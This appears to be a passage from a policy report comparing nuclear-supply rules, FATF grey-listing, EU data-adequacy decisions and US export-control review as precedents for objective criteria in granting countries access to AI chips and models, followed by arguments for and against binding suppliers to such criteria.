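If governments and developers agreed to adopt a shared standard for access to AI models, as Hurel proposes, someone would have to write it, apply it to friends as well as rivals, and deal with the countries that objected. Governments have done this in other fields for decades. Nuclear suppliers have agreed which countries may buy the machinery that makes nuclear fuel. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, grades countries on how well they fight money laundering. The EU decides which foreign privacy laws adequately protect Europeans' personal data.

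### A right to nuclear technology "without discrimination"

Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises every party's right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", as long as it keeps its promises about weapons. The parties also agree to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of nuclear equipment and information. Few treaties come closer to giving countries a general right to share in a powerful technology, but Article IV does not oblige any particular country to sell it.

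The same treaty divides countries by date. Only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states, so China and France could join in 1992 and keep their weapons. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons. The criterion is easy to check, but because the date is fixed, no other country can ever meet it.

India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian reactor, using heavy water from the United States. Seven supplier countries responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments. The group explains in *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that its members adopt guidelines by consensus and write them into national law. The guidelines are not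 legally binding, and each government decides its own export licences.

Since 1992, the main condition for selling reactors, fuel and other specifically nuclear items to a country without recognised nuclear weapons has been that the buyer accepts IAEA inspection of all its nuclear material. This condition does well on the objective-criteria test because any country can accept inspections, and the inspectors work for an international agency instead of the supplier.

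### Six criteria for making nuclear fuel

Enrichment plants raise the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing plants extract plutonium from used fuel. Both can produce material for power stations or bombs. Viski (2012), in *The Revised Nuclear Suppliers Group Guidelines*, points out that a country could lawfully import such a plant, use it to build a weapon and then exercise its right to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

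In 2004, after investigators exposed a smuggling network that sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers sell these plants only to countries that already had working ones. Nearly all the other members objected because the rule would have permanently excluded newcomers, however they behaved. France suggested criteria instead, and Canada drafted some. The United States accepted that approach in 2008.

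The 2008 draft contained objective criteria that the buyer had to meet, such as belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and having effective export controls. It also contained subjective criteria that the supplier should weigh, such as general stability and security, and whether the buyer had a "credible and coherent rationale" for wanting the plant.

Turkey opposed the subjective criteria because suppliers could refuse it on account of its neighbours, however good its own record. Canada, the Netherlands and South Africa argued that a country that had met the objective criteria should not face further tests. South Korea had promised North Korea in 1992 that it would not acquire enrichment or reprocessing plants, and did not want that promise to count against it permanently.

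An objective criterion caused as much trouble. The draft required buyers to sign the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors more information and short-notice access to more places. Anyone can check whether a country has signed it, but South Africa objected that the protocol was voluntary, and Brazil and Argentina, which inspect each other's nuclear sites through a joint agency, refused to sign. The dispute was about whether the Group could fairly demand the protocol, so being able to check who had signed did not help settle it.

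The members reached agreement in June 2011. Under the guidelines that the IAEA reproduces in *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016), a buyer of enrichment or reprocessing technology must:

1. belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and comply with it fully;
2. have no serious breach of its inspection agreement under consideration at the IAEA;
3. follow the Group's guidelines and have reported to the UN Security Council that its export controls are effective;
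4. promise the supplier not to make explosives, to accept permanent inspection and to respect limits on resale;
5. protect the material to a standard agreed with the supplier;
6. commit itself to IAEA safety standards.

All states that meet these criteria "are eligible" for enrichment technology, whereas the EU's list of drug countries was closed. But eligibility is worth little here, because the members replaced the subjective criteria with a provision that lets each supplier consider "any relevant factors" at its national discretion. Hibbs (2011), in *New Global Rules for Sensitive Nuclear Trade*, concludes that the change had no effect in substance. Viski found that since the Group began, no country had gained these technologies by openly importing them from a supplier. The new wording was better for Turkey, but a supplier could still refuse it because of its neighbours, and would no longer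 have to give that as the reason.

The members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group disagreed over the Additional Protocol, so they adopted deliberately vague wording. A buyer needs the protocol or, "pending this", suitable inspections that may include a regional arrangement. The Brazilian–Argentine agency promptly announced that the Group had recognised its system as an alternative to the protocol, while other members expected the two countries to sign the protocol eventually. The members probably could not have agreed on clearer wording, but the vagueness postponed their dispute until somebody applied to buy a plant.

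Under the guidelines, suppliers should also be especially cautious if more than one member has recently refused to sell related equipment to buyers in the country. A refusal can be good evidence of risk, but under this rule two suppliers acting on weak evidence can give all the others a reason to refuse. An AI supplier that counted past licence denials against a country would have the same problem.

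### An exemption for one country

By 2008 the United States wanted nuclear trade with India, which it saw as a counterweight to China. India did not accept inspection of all its nuclear sites, so the 1992 rule blocked this. On 6 September 2008 the members adopted by consensus a US-drafted statement (Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008)) that let suppliers sell nuclear items to India for civilian sites under IAEA inspection.

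*Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers' Group (NSG)* (2008) mentions India's energy needs and lists seven steps the country had taken voluntarily. They include separating its civilian sites from its military ones, committing to an Additional Protocol for the civilian sites, refusing to spread enrichment technology, controlling exports and continuing its moratorium on nuclear tests.

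The members could have turned those steps into a rule for any country outside the treaty. Pakistan would have had trouble meeting it in 2008, because its leading nuclear scientist, Abdul Qadeer Khan, had run the smuggling network exposed a few years earlier. The immediate result would have been much the same, but Pakistan would have known what it had to do. Instead the members wrote a rule that named India, four years after the WTO ruled against the EU's named list of twelve countries.

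By making an exception only for India, the suppliers avoided a general rule that would have shown every member of the treaty how to leave, build weapons and still buy reactors. This reasoning is respectable, but it also suits any government that wants to help a friend without having to help others.

Other suppliers had already found ways to supply friendly countries. In 2001 Russia sent 57 tons of fuel to an Indian power station under a clause meant for safety emergencies. According to *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* (Hibbs, 2024), China continued to supply reactors to Pakistan and said it had agreed to the sales before the 1992 rule. Other members objected in both cases but could not stop the sales.

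Arms Control Association's *NSG Membership Proposal Would Undermine Nonproliferation* (2016) argues that the exemption let India burn foreign uranium in its power stations and save its own for bombs, and that Pakistan responded by speeding up its weapons programme. Pakistan might have expanded the programme anyway, since India's army is much larger. In October 2026 a Pakistani nuclear adviser, Mazhar Jamil, was still calling for suppliers to withdraw the exemption (Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan sounds Alarm over India’s Submarine-Based Nuclear Weapons*). Hibbs thinks this is very unlikely, because withdrawal needs consensus too. A single friendly government can therefore protect India's status even if the facts behind it change.

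### Joining by criteria or by name

India and Pakistan both applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016. Since 2001, its members have considered five factors when a country applies, one of which is full compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty or an equivalent agreement. They introduced the list with the words "among others", so it is unclear whether they could admit a country outside the treaty.

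India wanted the members to judge it on its own record. Pakistan wanted criteria that would apply to every applicant, and China agreed, insisting on a formula that was "non-discriminatory and applicable to all" states outside the treaty (Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Suppliers Discuss Membership* (2016)). China also said the Group could not discuss any particular applicant until it had settled the general question, according to Dawn's *China against India-specific NSG waiver*. Indian officials counted at least 32 countries that had spoken for India, but The Hindu reported that Brazil and Turkey also wanted criteria agreed first, and that Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and Switzerland were concerned about the treaty.

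In December 2016 the Group's former chairman, Rafael Grossi, circulated a draft of nine commitments for applicants outside the treaty. They resembled the steps India had taken in 2008, except that a country admitted to the Group would also have to join any consensus to admit another. The Arms Control Association objected that India would not have to do more than it had already promised. Although the criteria were neutral, Pakistan could have met them all, joined the Group and still been unable to buy a reactor under the 1992 rule, because the 2008 exemption covered only India.

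The members did not agree on the draft, and both applications were still pending in late 2024, along with newer ones from Jordan and Namibia. China's position meets the objective-criteria test better than India's. It also protects Pakistan, China's ally, and lets China hold up India's application without criticising India. A government can use a demand for general criteria to delay a decision, especially when every member can veto the criteria.

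### How the Financial Action Task Force grades countries

The Group of Seven rich countries founded the Task Force in 1989. It has about 40 members, but it and its regional partner bodies evaluate some 200 countries and territories. Experts from other governments read a country's laws and visit it. They grade its laws against 40 recommendations on matters such as reporting suspicious payments, and its results on 11 "immediate outcomes", such as whether the authorities confiscate criminals' money.

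According to FinIntegrity, the experts give each outcome one of four grades. "High" means that the country needs only minor improvements, "substantial" that it needs moderate ones, "moderate" that it needs major ones, and "low" that it achieves the outcome to a negligible extent or not at all.

A country faces a review for listing if it gets "low" for at least six outcomes, or if it gets "low" or "moderate" for at least nine, including at least two lows. Suppose Osterra gets five lows and six substantials, while Valdune gets two lows, seven moderates and two substantials. Valdune faces a review and Osterra doesn't, although Osterra has more lows. Either government can work out its position as soon as it has its grades, even if it disagrees with the weighting. The United States got a "low" in 2016 for letting people hide who owns companies, but it did well on most other outcomes and was far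 from the threshold.

A country can face a review because it got poor grades, because its laws are too weak, because it won't take part in evaluations, or because a member nominates it as a particular risk. After a bad evaluation the country normally has a year to make progress. A review group then makes a recommendation, and the members decide by consensus. The most serious cases go on a "black list", which in recent years has consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. The rest go on the "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring.

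Each grey-listed country agrees to an action plan with its own tasks and deadlines. When the country has finished the plan, experts visit to check that the reforms are working, and the members vote on removing it from the list. The United Arab Emirates left the list this way in February 2024, after almost two years, and Senegal did in October 2024 (Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF outcomes of plenary on 23-25 October 2024* (2024)). BIS's list of five countries for AI chips has no such process for removing a country.

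Pakistan had a harder time. It went on the grey list in June 2018, after the United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed the listing. By June 2021 it had completed 26 of the 27 tasks in its plan, but the Task Force kept it on the list and added a second plan based on a newer evaluation. A few weeks later India's foreign minister told members of his party that their government's efforts had kept Pakistan there. Pakistan left the list in October 2022. The delay may have been justified, because the unfinished task, prosecuting terrorist leaders, was important. But India is a member of the Task Force, and its minister's boast made it harder for Pakistanis to believe that the delay was justified.

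### What grey-listing costs

The Task Force does not tell banks to apply extra checks to customers in grey-listed countries, but many do so anyway. In 2021 Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, economists at the International Monetary Fund, studied 89 emerging and developing economies and estimated that grey-listing cut the money flowing in from abroad by an average of 7.6% of GDP. In 2016 Matthew Collin and colleagues used records of international bank messages and found that listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad but sent about as many as before.

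The first estimate is very large and calls for some caution, because countries often get listed during political or financial trouble that would scare off investors anyway. Kida and Paetzold's statistical method picks out other likely causes from many candidates, but no method is certain to catch them all. Even if the true effect were a third of their estimate, a country with a $100 billion economy would lose about $2.5 billion in inflows.

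### Why so many poor countries were on the list

The grey list had 24 countries on it in late October 2024. Fourteen were African, and nine were on the UN's list of least developed countries, which covers fewer than a quarter of the world's states. Three were European: Bulgaria, Croatia and Monaco.

These numbers do not prove that the assessors were biased, because a country with few trained investigators and slow courts will confiscate little criminal money and get a low grade. But the Task Force exists to protect the international financial system, and a country with tiny banks can do little damage to it, however badly it supervises them. Much of the world's illicit money passes through large financial centres with good laws and capable courts. The grades measured how well a country's controls worked, but the Task Force needed to measure how much dirty money could get through. As with smuggled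 chips, the two measures can identify different countries.

FATF (2024) announced new criteria in October. In the next round of evaluations, a country with poor enough grades will get priority for review only if it is a member of the Task Force, is a high-income country with more than two banks, or has a financial sector of more than $10 billion. The previous threshold was $5 billion. The Task Force will not give priority to a least developed country unless its members agree that the country poses a significant risk, and may then give it two years instead of one to improve. It expects the changes to halve the number of low-capacity countries on the list.

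The new criteria fit the purpose better than the old ones, and the Task Force relies on the UN and the World Bank to decide which countries are poor or rich. Angola, a least developed country, still went on the grey list eight days after the announcement because the old criteria applied to it. Sparing countries like Angola in future does not put any pressure on London or New York. Tom Keatinge of RUSI wanted the Task Force to go further and apply "higher standards to the international financial centers" that illicit money flows through (RUSI's *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024)).

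Consensus also protects powerful countries. The Task Force suspended Russia's membership in 2023 over its invasion of Ukraine, but it has not listed Russia despite the Ukrainian government's repeated requests.

### Whose privacy law is good enough

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company can freely send Europeans' personal data to a foreign country if the European Commission has decided that the country protects such data adequately. Otherwise the company generally has to use special contracts or other safeguards, which are more work and less certain. Article 45 lists what the Commission must consider, including the rule of law, public authorities' access to data, whether people can enforce their rights in court, and whether an independent regulator exists. The foreign protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, as Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework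 Survives Legal Challenge* explains, but the foreign law can use different methods.

The Commission's lawyers assess these factors, none of which is a number, by reading the foreign country's laws and questioning its officials. They then write a long decision, which the EU publishes. European privacy regulators give an opinion, representatives of the member states vote, and the Commission must review the decision at least every four years. Anyone can compare the published reasons with the foreign law, so a criterion can be checked even if it cannot be measured the way TPP can.

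The Commission is much less constrained in choosing which countries to assess. In a 2017 policy paper it said it would consider trade with the EU, the volume of data, the country's role as a model for its region, and the overall political relationship. A small country with an excellent law has no right to an assessment and can therefore wait indefinitely. By mid-2025 no African country had received a favourable decision.

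### The two rulings against decisions that favoured the United States

The Commission approved transfers to the United States in 2000, under an arrangement called Safe Harbour. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish regulator about Facebook after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance in 2013. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decision, objecting that American authorities could get general access to the content of people's messages and that Europeans had no legal remedy.

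The Commission approved a replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2016. The court struck that down too, in 2020, because American surveillance programmes were not limited to what was strictly necessary, and because the official who was supposed to handle Europeans' complaints was not independent and could not give binding orders to the intelligence agencies. JD Supra's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* attributes both rulings to the failure of American surveillance to meet EU standards for privacy and redress.

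In both cases the Commission had bent the test for a powerful partner, under strong commercial pressure because thousands of companies used the arrangements. A European whose data was at stake exposed this, not a government or a rival country. He could go to court because the law gave him a right that the Commission had weakened by favouring that partner.

The rulings also changed US policy. In 2022 President Biden ordered agencies to limit surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate, and set up a court to review Europeans' complaints. The Commission approved a third arrangement in 2023. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament who sits on the board of France's privacy regulator, challenged it in a personal capacity (Allioui, 2025, *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*).

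The EU's lower court, the General Court, dismissed Latombe's case on 3 September 2025. It accepted that the new review court provides judicial oversight after data is collected, and that American security rules need not be identical to European ones (Baker McKenzie's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework*). But it judged the decision on the facts of 2023. In January 2025 President Trump had dismissed the Democratic members of the board that oversees privacy in American intelligence work, and it was for the Commission to consider whether that changed anything. Latombe appealed on 31 October to the Court of Justice, which has ruled against both American arrangements it has examined. According to Euronews (2025), the next evaluation of the current arrangement is due in 2027.

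Americans have long complained that the EU holds them to a standard its own members don't have to meet, because the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. The complaint has some merit. France and Germany also run large surveillance programmes, and the Commission cannot cut off data sent to Paris. European courts do limit some of what those countries' agencies may demand from telephone and internet companies, but the Commission does not inspect the agencies as it inspects foreign ones. An AI supplier would be open to the same complaint if it judged foreign customs controls by criteria that its own would fail.

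### What an exporter can challenge in the United States

Most American agencies have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and defend the final version in court if somebody sues. The 2018 export-control law (*50 U.S.C. § 4821*) exempts export controls from the general statutes on rule-making, hearings and court review, with exceptions such as penalty cases. BIS could therefore put its November 2026 list of five countries into effect three days after releasing it.

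The law requires the President to notify two congressional committees before any change to the regulations and to explain its "intent and rationale" (U.S. Code). The committees need not publish the explanation, and a country on the list has no right to see it.

The exemption for export controls is old. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) describes Commerce Department export decisions as having been "nearly impossible to challenge effectively in court". That year the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises the government on procedure, recommended repealing the exemption because it thought ordinary review would not harm foreign policy or national security. Congress kept the exemption when it rewrote the export control law in 2018. In March 2025 the State Department declared that all federal efforts to control international trade were a "foreign affairs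 function", which would exempt them from the same procedures. Lawyers told Export Compliance Daily, in *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025), that the courts would ultimately decide whether it does. The declaration matters more for tariffs than for chip export controls, which were already exempt.

Lawsuits by two Chinese companies show how much the exemption matters. In January 2021 the Defense Department put the phone maker Xiaomi on a list of military companies under a law that allows ordinary court review. Its evidence included the company's investment in 5G and AI and a state award to its chief executive. In March a federal judge found this evidence far too thin and suspended the listing, and the department dropped it in May. BIS had put the textile company Changji Esquel on its list of restricted companies over allegations of forced labour,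 which the company denied. In 2022 an appeals court in Washington held that the company could not get ordinary review. It could win only by showing that BIS had clearly exceeded its legal powers, which the court thought it was unlikely to do.

If BIS intends to refuse a licence, it must tell the applicant why, as far as national security allows, and give the applicant 20 days to respond. If the licence is refused, the applicant can appeal to a senior Commerce Department official, usually within 45 days. The applicant cannot use the appeal to challenge the regulation itself, so it can argue that its own shipment is safe but not that Malaysia should come off the list. A company on the restricted list can ask to be removed. A committee of several departments can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

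Courts have ways to deal with the reasons given for these limits, which are that export officials rely on secret intelligence, have to act before a shipment leaves, and know more than judges do about weapons and smuggling. Judges can read classified evidence in private, defer to officials' predictions, and leave a rule in force while they review it. The Xiaomi judge could see that an award to a chief executive was weak evidence without knowing anything about missiles.

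### Writing, proving and appealing

| | Nuclear supply | Financial lists | EU data transfers | US export control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the criteria? | Supplier governments, by consensus | Task Force members, by consensus | EU legislators, with courts interpreting them | Congress in outline, BIS and other agencies in detail |
| Who supplies the evidence? | IAEA inspectors, and each supplier | The country itself and visiting experts | The Commission, from foreign laws and officials | US agencies, partly from intelligence |
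| Are reasons published? | The guidelines are; refusals usually are not | Yes, in a full evaluation report | Yes for approvals; seldom for countries left waiting | General reasons for rules; licence decisions are confidential |
| Can a country appeal? | No | Not to a court, but it can argue its case to the members | Possibly, if it loses an approval | No, except through diplomacy |

The suppliers or their allies write the criteria in all four. The Nuclear Suppliers Group concedes in its own account that outsiders resent requirements "made without their participation". The Task Force is more open because it runs evaluations through regional bodies that most countries belong to, but its members control the final list. A chip supplier could at least let recipient countries comment on draft criteria. When governments commented on the draft nuclear guidelines, Turkey and South Africa forced changes,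 but they had a veto. A country that can only comment may be ignored.

Outside evidence seems to restrain favouritism more than the wording of the criteria does. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group can't easily invent a country's failure to accept IAEA inspections, but when they agreed to consider "any relevant factors", they left each government to supply its own evidence. AI has no equivalent of the IAEA. The closest thing for chips would be a body that could check serial numbers in data centres for several supplying countries.

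A Task Force report gives a country like Valdune a list of things to fix and a visit once it has fixed them, which is probably more useful to a small government than a lawsuit. The right to go to court helps more when a supplier has been too generous to a friendly country, because that country won't complain. Under EU law, Schrems could challenge an approval that favoured the United States. Nobody in Singapore or Valdune has a comparable way to make an American court examine why the Emirates got better terms for chips.

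## Arguments for and against binding suppliers to objective criteria

Governments that cannot sue a chip supplier can still try to get other governments to agree on a principle. For AI, the closest they have come is a resolution that China proposed and the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024.

### Who has asked for equal treatment

The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (resolution 78/311, 2024) calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for safe and trustworthy AI, and for all states to have equal opportunities to develop and use it. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, although the United States was already restricting chip sales to China.

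Suppliers can easily accept this wording. The resolution is a recommendation and leaves out military AI. A "business environment" usually means the way a government treats companies in its own market, so a state could welcome every foreign AI company and still refuse to sell chips abroad. The members agreed only to encourage technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", which lets a supplier decline.

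In its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs declared that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". It opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become the "exclusive game" of a few countries and companies, and named the shortage of chips as a bottleneck (*China proposes new global AI cooperation organisation*).

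A year later, at a conference in Shanghai, Xi's *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026) urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026) supports "equal rights, opportunities and rules for all countries" and suggests writing international trade rules for AI. At the conference, twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai and open to every state.

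Other meetings have mostly asked for wider access to AI rather than equal treatment of countries. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN members promised to close digital divides and to start a global dialogue on AI. In February 2026, at a summit in India, 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. In the text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), they recognise the importance of making AI resources cheaper and easier to get and "take note" of a voluntary charter on the subject, but do not mention treating countries alike. The United States, Iran and Cuba all endorsed the declaration, although the United States embargoes the other two, so it evidently commits its signatories to little. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the week "thinner on binding commitments"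 than on investment.

The UN dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026 with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). The co-chairs reported agreement on the need for investment, cooperation and access to technology, and on building "capacity, not access alone" (UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in the consultations before the dialogue, while most other groups put safety first. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asks for financing and measurable progress (*SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026*, 2026).

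| Text | On wider access | On equal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/311 (2024) | Training, finance and technology transfer on agreed terms | A "non-discriminatory business environment" |
| New Delhi Declaration (February 2026) | Cheaper and easier access, by voluntary means | Nothing |
| UN co-chairs' points of agreement (July 2026) | Investment, cooperation and access to technology | Nothing |
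| Shanghai chair's statement (July 2026) | Help based on developing countries' real needs | "Equal rights, opportunities and rules" |

A supplier could widen access while treating countries less equally, for example by doubling its sales to developing countries but sending all the extra chips to three allies. It could also treat every country equally by selling to none. Equal terms do little for a government that can't afford any chips, which probably explains why poorer countries ask mainly for money and training. China can afford all the chips it wants but complains that the United States won't let it buy them.

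### How the same governments behave as suppliers

In December 2024 China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, which are used in chips and weapons. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that the ban is widely seen as retaliation for American chip controls. China has suspended it until 27 January 2027 but still bars sales to American military users. A ban on one named country is unequal treatment, even if China imposed it in response to unequal treatment by the United States.

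China's licensing of rare earths looks neutral by comparison, because since April 2025 exporters have needed a licence to send seven of these metals to any country. One of the seven is yttrium, which protects turbine blades from heat. Chinese customs figures in UA.News' *China extends rare-earth export restriction pause* show that Japan received 4,000 kilograms of yttrium oxide in September 2026, down from 51,000 a year earlier. China's total exports were about two fifths of their 2023–2024 average, so Japan seems to have lost far more than most buyers. Relations between the two countries had soured in November 2025, when Japan's prime minister suggested that an attack on Taiwan could draw in Japanese forces.

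One month's shipments can be misleading, and a Japanese official blamed a worldwide shortage. But if Chinese officials were punishing Japan, they could do it without a discriminatory rule, by leaving licence applications unanswered. The objective-criteria test therefore has to cover individual licence decisions as well as the list of controlled goods.

China has since proposed controls on AI itself. On 16 October 2026 it published a draft covering 23 AI technologies, including the weights and source code of the strongest models. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (Straits Times, 2026) reports that the draft would restrict exports of core technology for models trained on "important data" if they have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*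 (Shivam, 2026) also mentions a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations. Foreigners could still use the models online, and the rules would not cover technology that developers had already published. The wider proposal covers 40 technologies, including some in solar power and medicine. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (Akin, 2026) reports that China would ban exports of 14 of them and require licences for the rest.

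The commerce ministry said the measures were not aimed at any country. The draft does better on that point than the American list of five countries, because it states a purpose, uses numbers and applies to all destinations. Officials took public comments until 15 November. The top-ten criterion is awkward, since a model could become exportable because rivals had released better ones. The larger uncertainty is how officials would decide on licences, since Japan's yttrium supply apparently stopped at that stage.

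The draft also fits poorly with Xi's speech, which warned against stretching the idea of national security. Three months later, his government cited national security to restrict AI exports. Nine days before the speech, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) had reported that officials were discussing such limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Xi's offers of help also lacked criteria. He promised an AI weather-warning system to 30 countries without saying how China would choose them.

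The American government objects when other countries discriminate against American companies. In 2019 the US Trade Representative found that France's tax on digital services did so, and threatened tariffs. But the US also leads Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories that cooperates on supplies of chips, AI and minerals. India, which won a WTO case against the EU's closed list, later accepted a nuclear exemption that named India alone.

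This inconsistency suggests that suppliers will not keep to the principle just because they have endorsed it. The principle is still probably fair, since all governments want such a rule when they are the weaker party.

### The case for criteria

One argument for binding suppliers starts from sovereign equality, the first principle in the UN Charter. By itself this principle proves little, since it protects a supplier's freedom to choose its trading partners as much as a buyer's claim to fair treatment. The argument is stronger when a supplier government restricts trade between foreign companies. When Washington refuses a licence for a chip going from Taiwan to Thailand, it stops a Taiwanese company from selling to a Thai one, and neither company's owners can vote in American elections. A government that exercises this much power over foreigners arguably owes them a reason they can check.

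The United States answers that chipmakers use American technology and accepted American conditions along with it. That justifies imposing conditions, but hardly arbitrary ones. The argument from sovereign equality is weaker when a customer wants to use a model on an American company's computers and the company declines. It is strong again when the American government forbids a willing company to serve foreigners, as it did in June 2026.

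Criteria could also protect recipients from coercion. In *Cut Off*, the policy writer Anton Leicht expects the American government to use its influence over the newest models to get its way in unrelated disputes. He notes that it already threatens to withhold intelligence to break trade deadlocks. Suppose a country runs its hospitals and tax office on a foreign model. If the supplier has bound itself to end the service only for listed reasons, such as diversion or cyberattacks, a threat to end it over fishing rights is less believable.

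A supplier can break a promise to follow objective criteria, and is most likely to do so in a crisis. Other customers who saw the breach might then leave, but only if they had another supplier to turn to. Competition between American and Chinese models may therefore protect Valdune as much as any written rule does.

Investors have a more practical reason to want criteria, which is that export rules can change after they have bought chips. American chip rules for Malaysia changed, or nearly changed, four times between January 2025 and November 2026. Suppose a company spends $600 million on 20,000 chips for Valdune, and there is a 10% chance each year that the supplier will stop licensing replacements. The chance of losing supply within five years is about 41%, and lenders will charge for that risk.

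If a supplier published a list of favoured countries and never changed it, companies in those countries could plan with confidence. Predictability is therefore a reason to prefer fixed rules to case-by-case discretion, but not a reason to require that the rules be fair. Objective criteria do have one advantage over a fixed list for investors in a country that is not on it, since they can see what would have to change before they could build there.

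The most ambitious argument links access to safety. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a paper for the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, proposes a treaty limited to two extreme dangers, loss of human control over the most advanced systems and their misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. It would apply only to models that took roughly 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations to train and were clearly more capable than earlier ones. American, Chinese and European developers would have the same duties, because "safety rules should follow what systems can do, not who built them."

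Stauffacher thinks most countries will reject such a treaty unless it also gives them access to AI. Otherwise, he thinks, they will conclude that the countries with the technology are "pulling up the ladder behind them". His model is the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but he also treats it as a warning because many developing countries think the nuclear powers never delivered their side. He wants access to be "real, funded, and early".

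One objection is that most countries' signatures would add little, because only a few states have companies that train models of that size, and an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of those companies. But developers can train models in rented data centres abroad. A country with cheap electricity and no safety rules could attract developers who want to avoid the treaty, and tracing the chips would require help from customs officers in many countries. The need for cooperation gives Malaysia or the Emirates a strong bargaining position, but does very little for a country with no data centres and no spare power.

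Stauffacher's principle of neutrality also covers only developers' duties. He does not propose that suppliers sell to all countries on the same terms, and the help he recommends is mainly open models, pooled computing power and development finance. The objective-criteria test would fill a gap in his bargain, because a country that accepts inspectors in return for access needs to know which failures could end that access. Otherwise the supplier could obtain the country's safety commitments and then withdraw access for some other reason.

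### Trust, gaming and secret evidence

Opponents of binding criteria point out that some of the best evidence about a country is hard to score. Because American and Japanese officials have worked together for decades, an American official may rightly believe that the Japanese government would act on a private warning about a smuggler. Similarly, a bank manager who has known a borrower for 20 years can know things that a credit score leaves out.

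Much of this knowledge can be turned into numbers. A supplier could record how many of its requests for help a government answered, how long the answers took and how many suspects the government prosecuted. Officials who rely on a general sense that a country is friendly can also be wrong. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway, companies from two close American allies, secretly sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers.

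Objective criteria would still leave out some knowledge, such as a judgement about which side a government would take in a war over Taiwan. Financial regulators combine scores with judgement when they decide which banks are important to the global financial system. They score banks on published indicators, including size and cross-border business, and list every bank above a cut-off. Supervisors may override the score only in exceptional cases and with documented evidence. Stauffacher suggests a similar mixture for deciding which AI models to regulate. A chip supplier could use it for countries, letting officials move a country one step up or down from its score if they publish how often they do so and on what kinds of grounds.

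Published criteria also invite gaming. The World Bank used to rank countries by how easy it was to do business in them. India's government set out to reach the top 50, and the country rose from 142nd to 63rd in five years. Some of the reforms were real, but the ranking measured conditions mainly in Mumbai and Delhi, so improvements there counted for far more than those elsewhere. The people who compile the scores can cheat as well. The World Bank abandoned the ranking in 2021 after investigators found that staff had altered data in favour of China and several other countries.

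A supplier can make its criteria harder to game by measuring results instead of laws. If the criterion is whether inspectors can find the chips, the easiest way to pass is to keep them. But an operator could keep its chips in place and let a barred company use them remotely, so inspectors would also have to check customer records and arrive with little notice.

Secret evidence is a harder problem, and the UN Security Council has faced a version of it. In 2009 it created an ombudsperson for people on its Al-Qaida sanctions list, who had no way to see the case against them. The ombudsperson asks governments for their evidence, some of it confidential, and recommends whether a name should stay. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove someone has taken effect unless all 15 members of the sanctions committee reject it or one of them refers the case to the Council. Dozens of people have been removed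 from the list this way. Governments may withhold their evidence, but they then risk having the person removed.

Washington and Beijing seem unlikely to give an outsider that power over their export controls, but either might accept someone who could only advise. If the adviser said publicly that the evidence against Brazil was weak, that would embarrass the officials responsible and give Brazil something to use in negotiations.

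### Bargaining power and companies' freedom to choose

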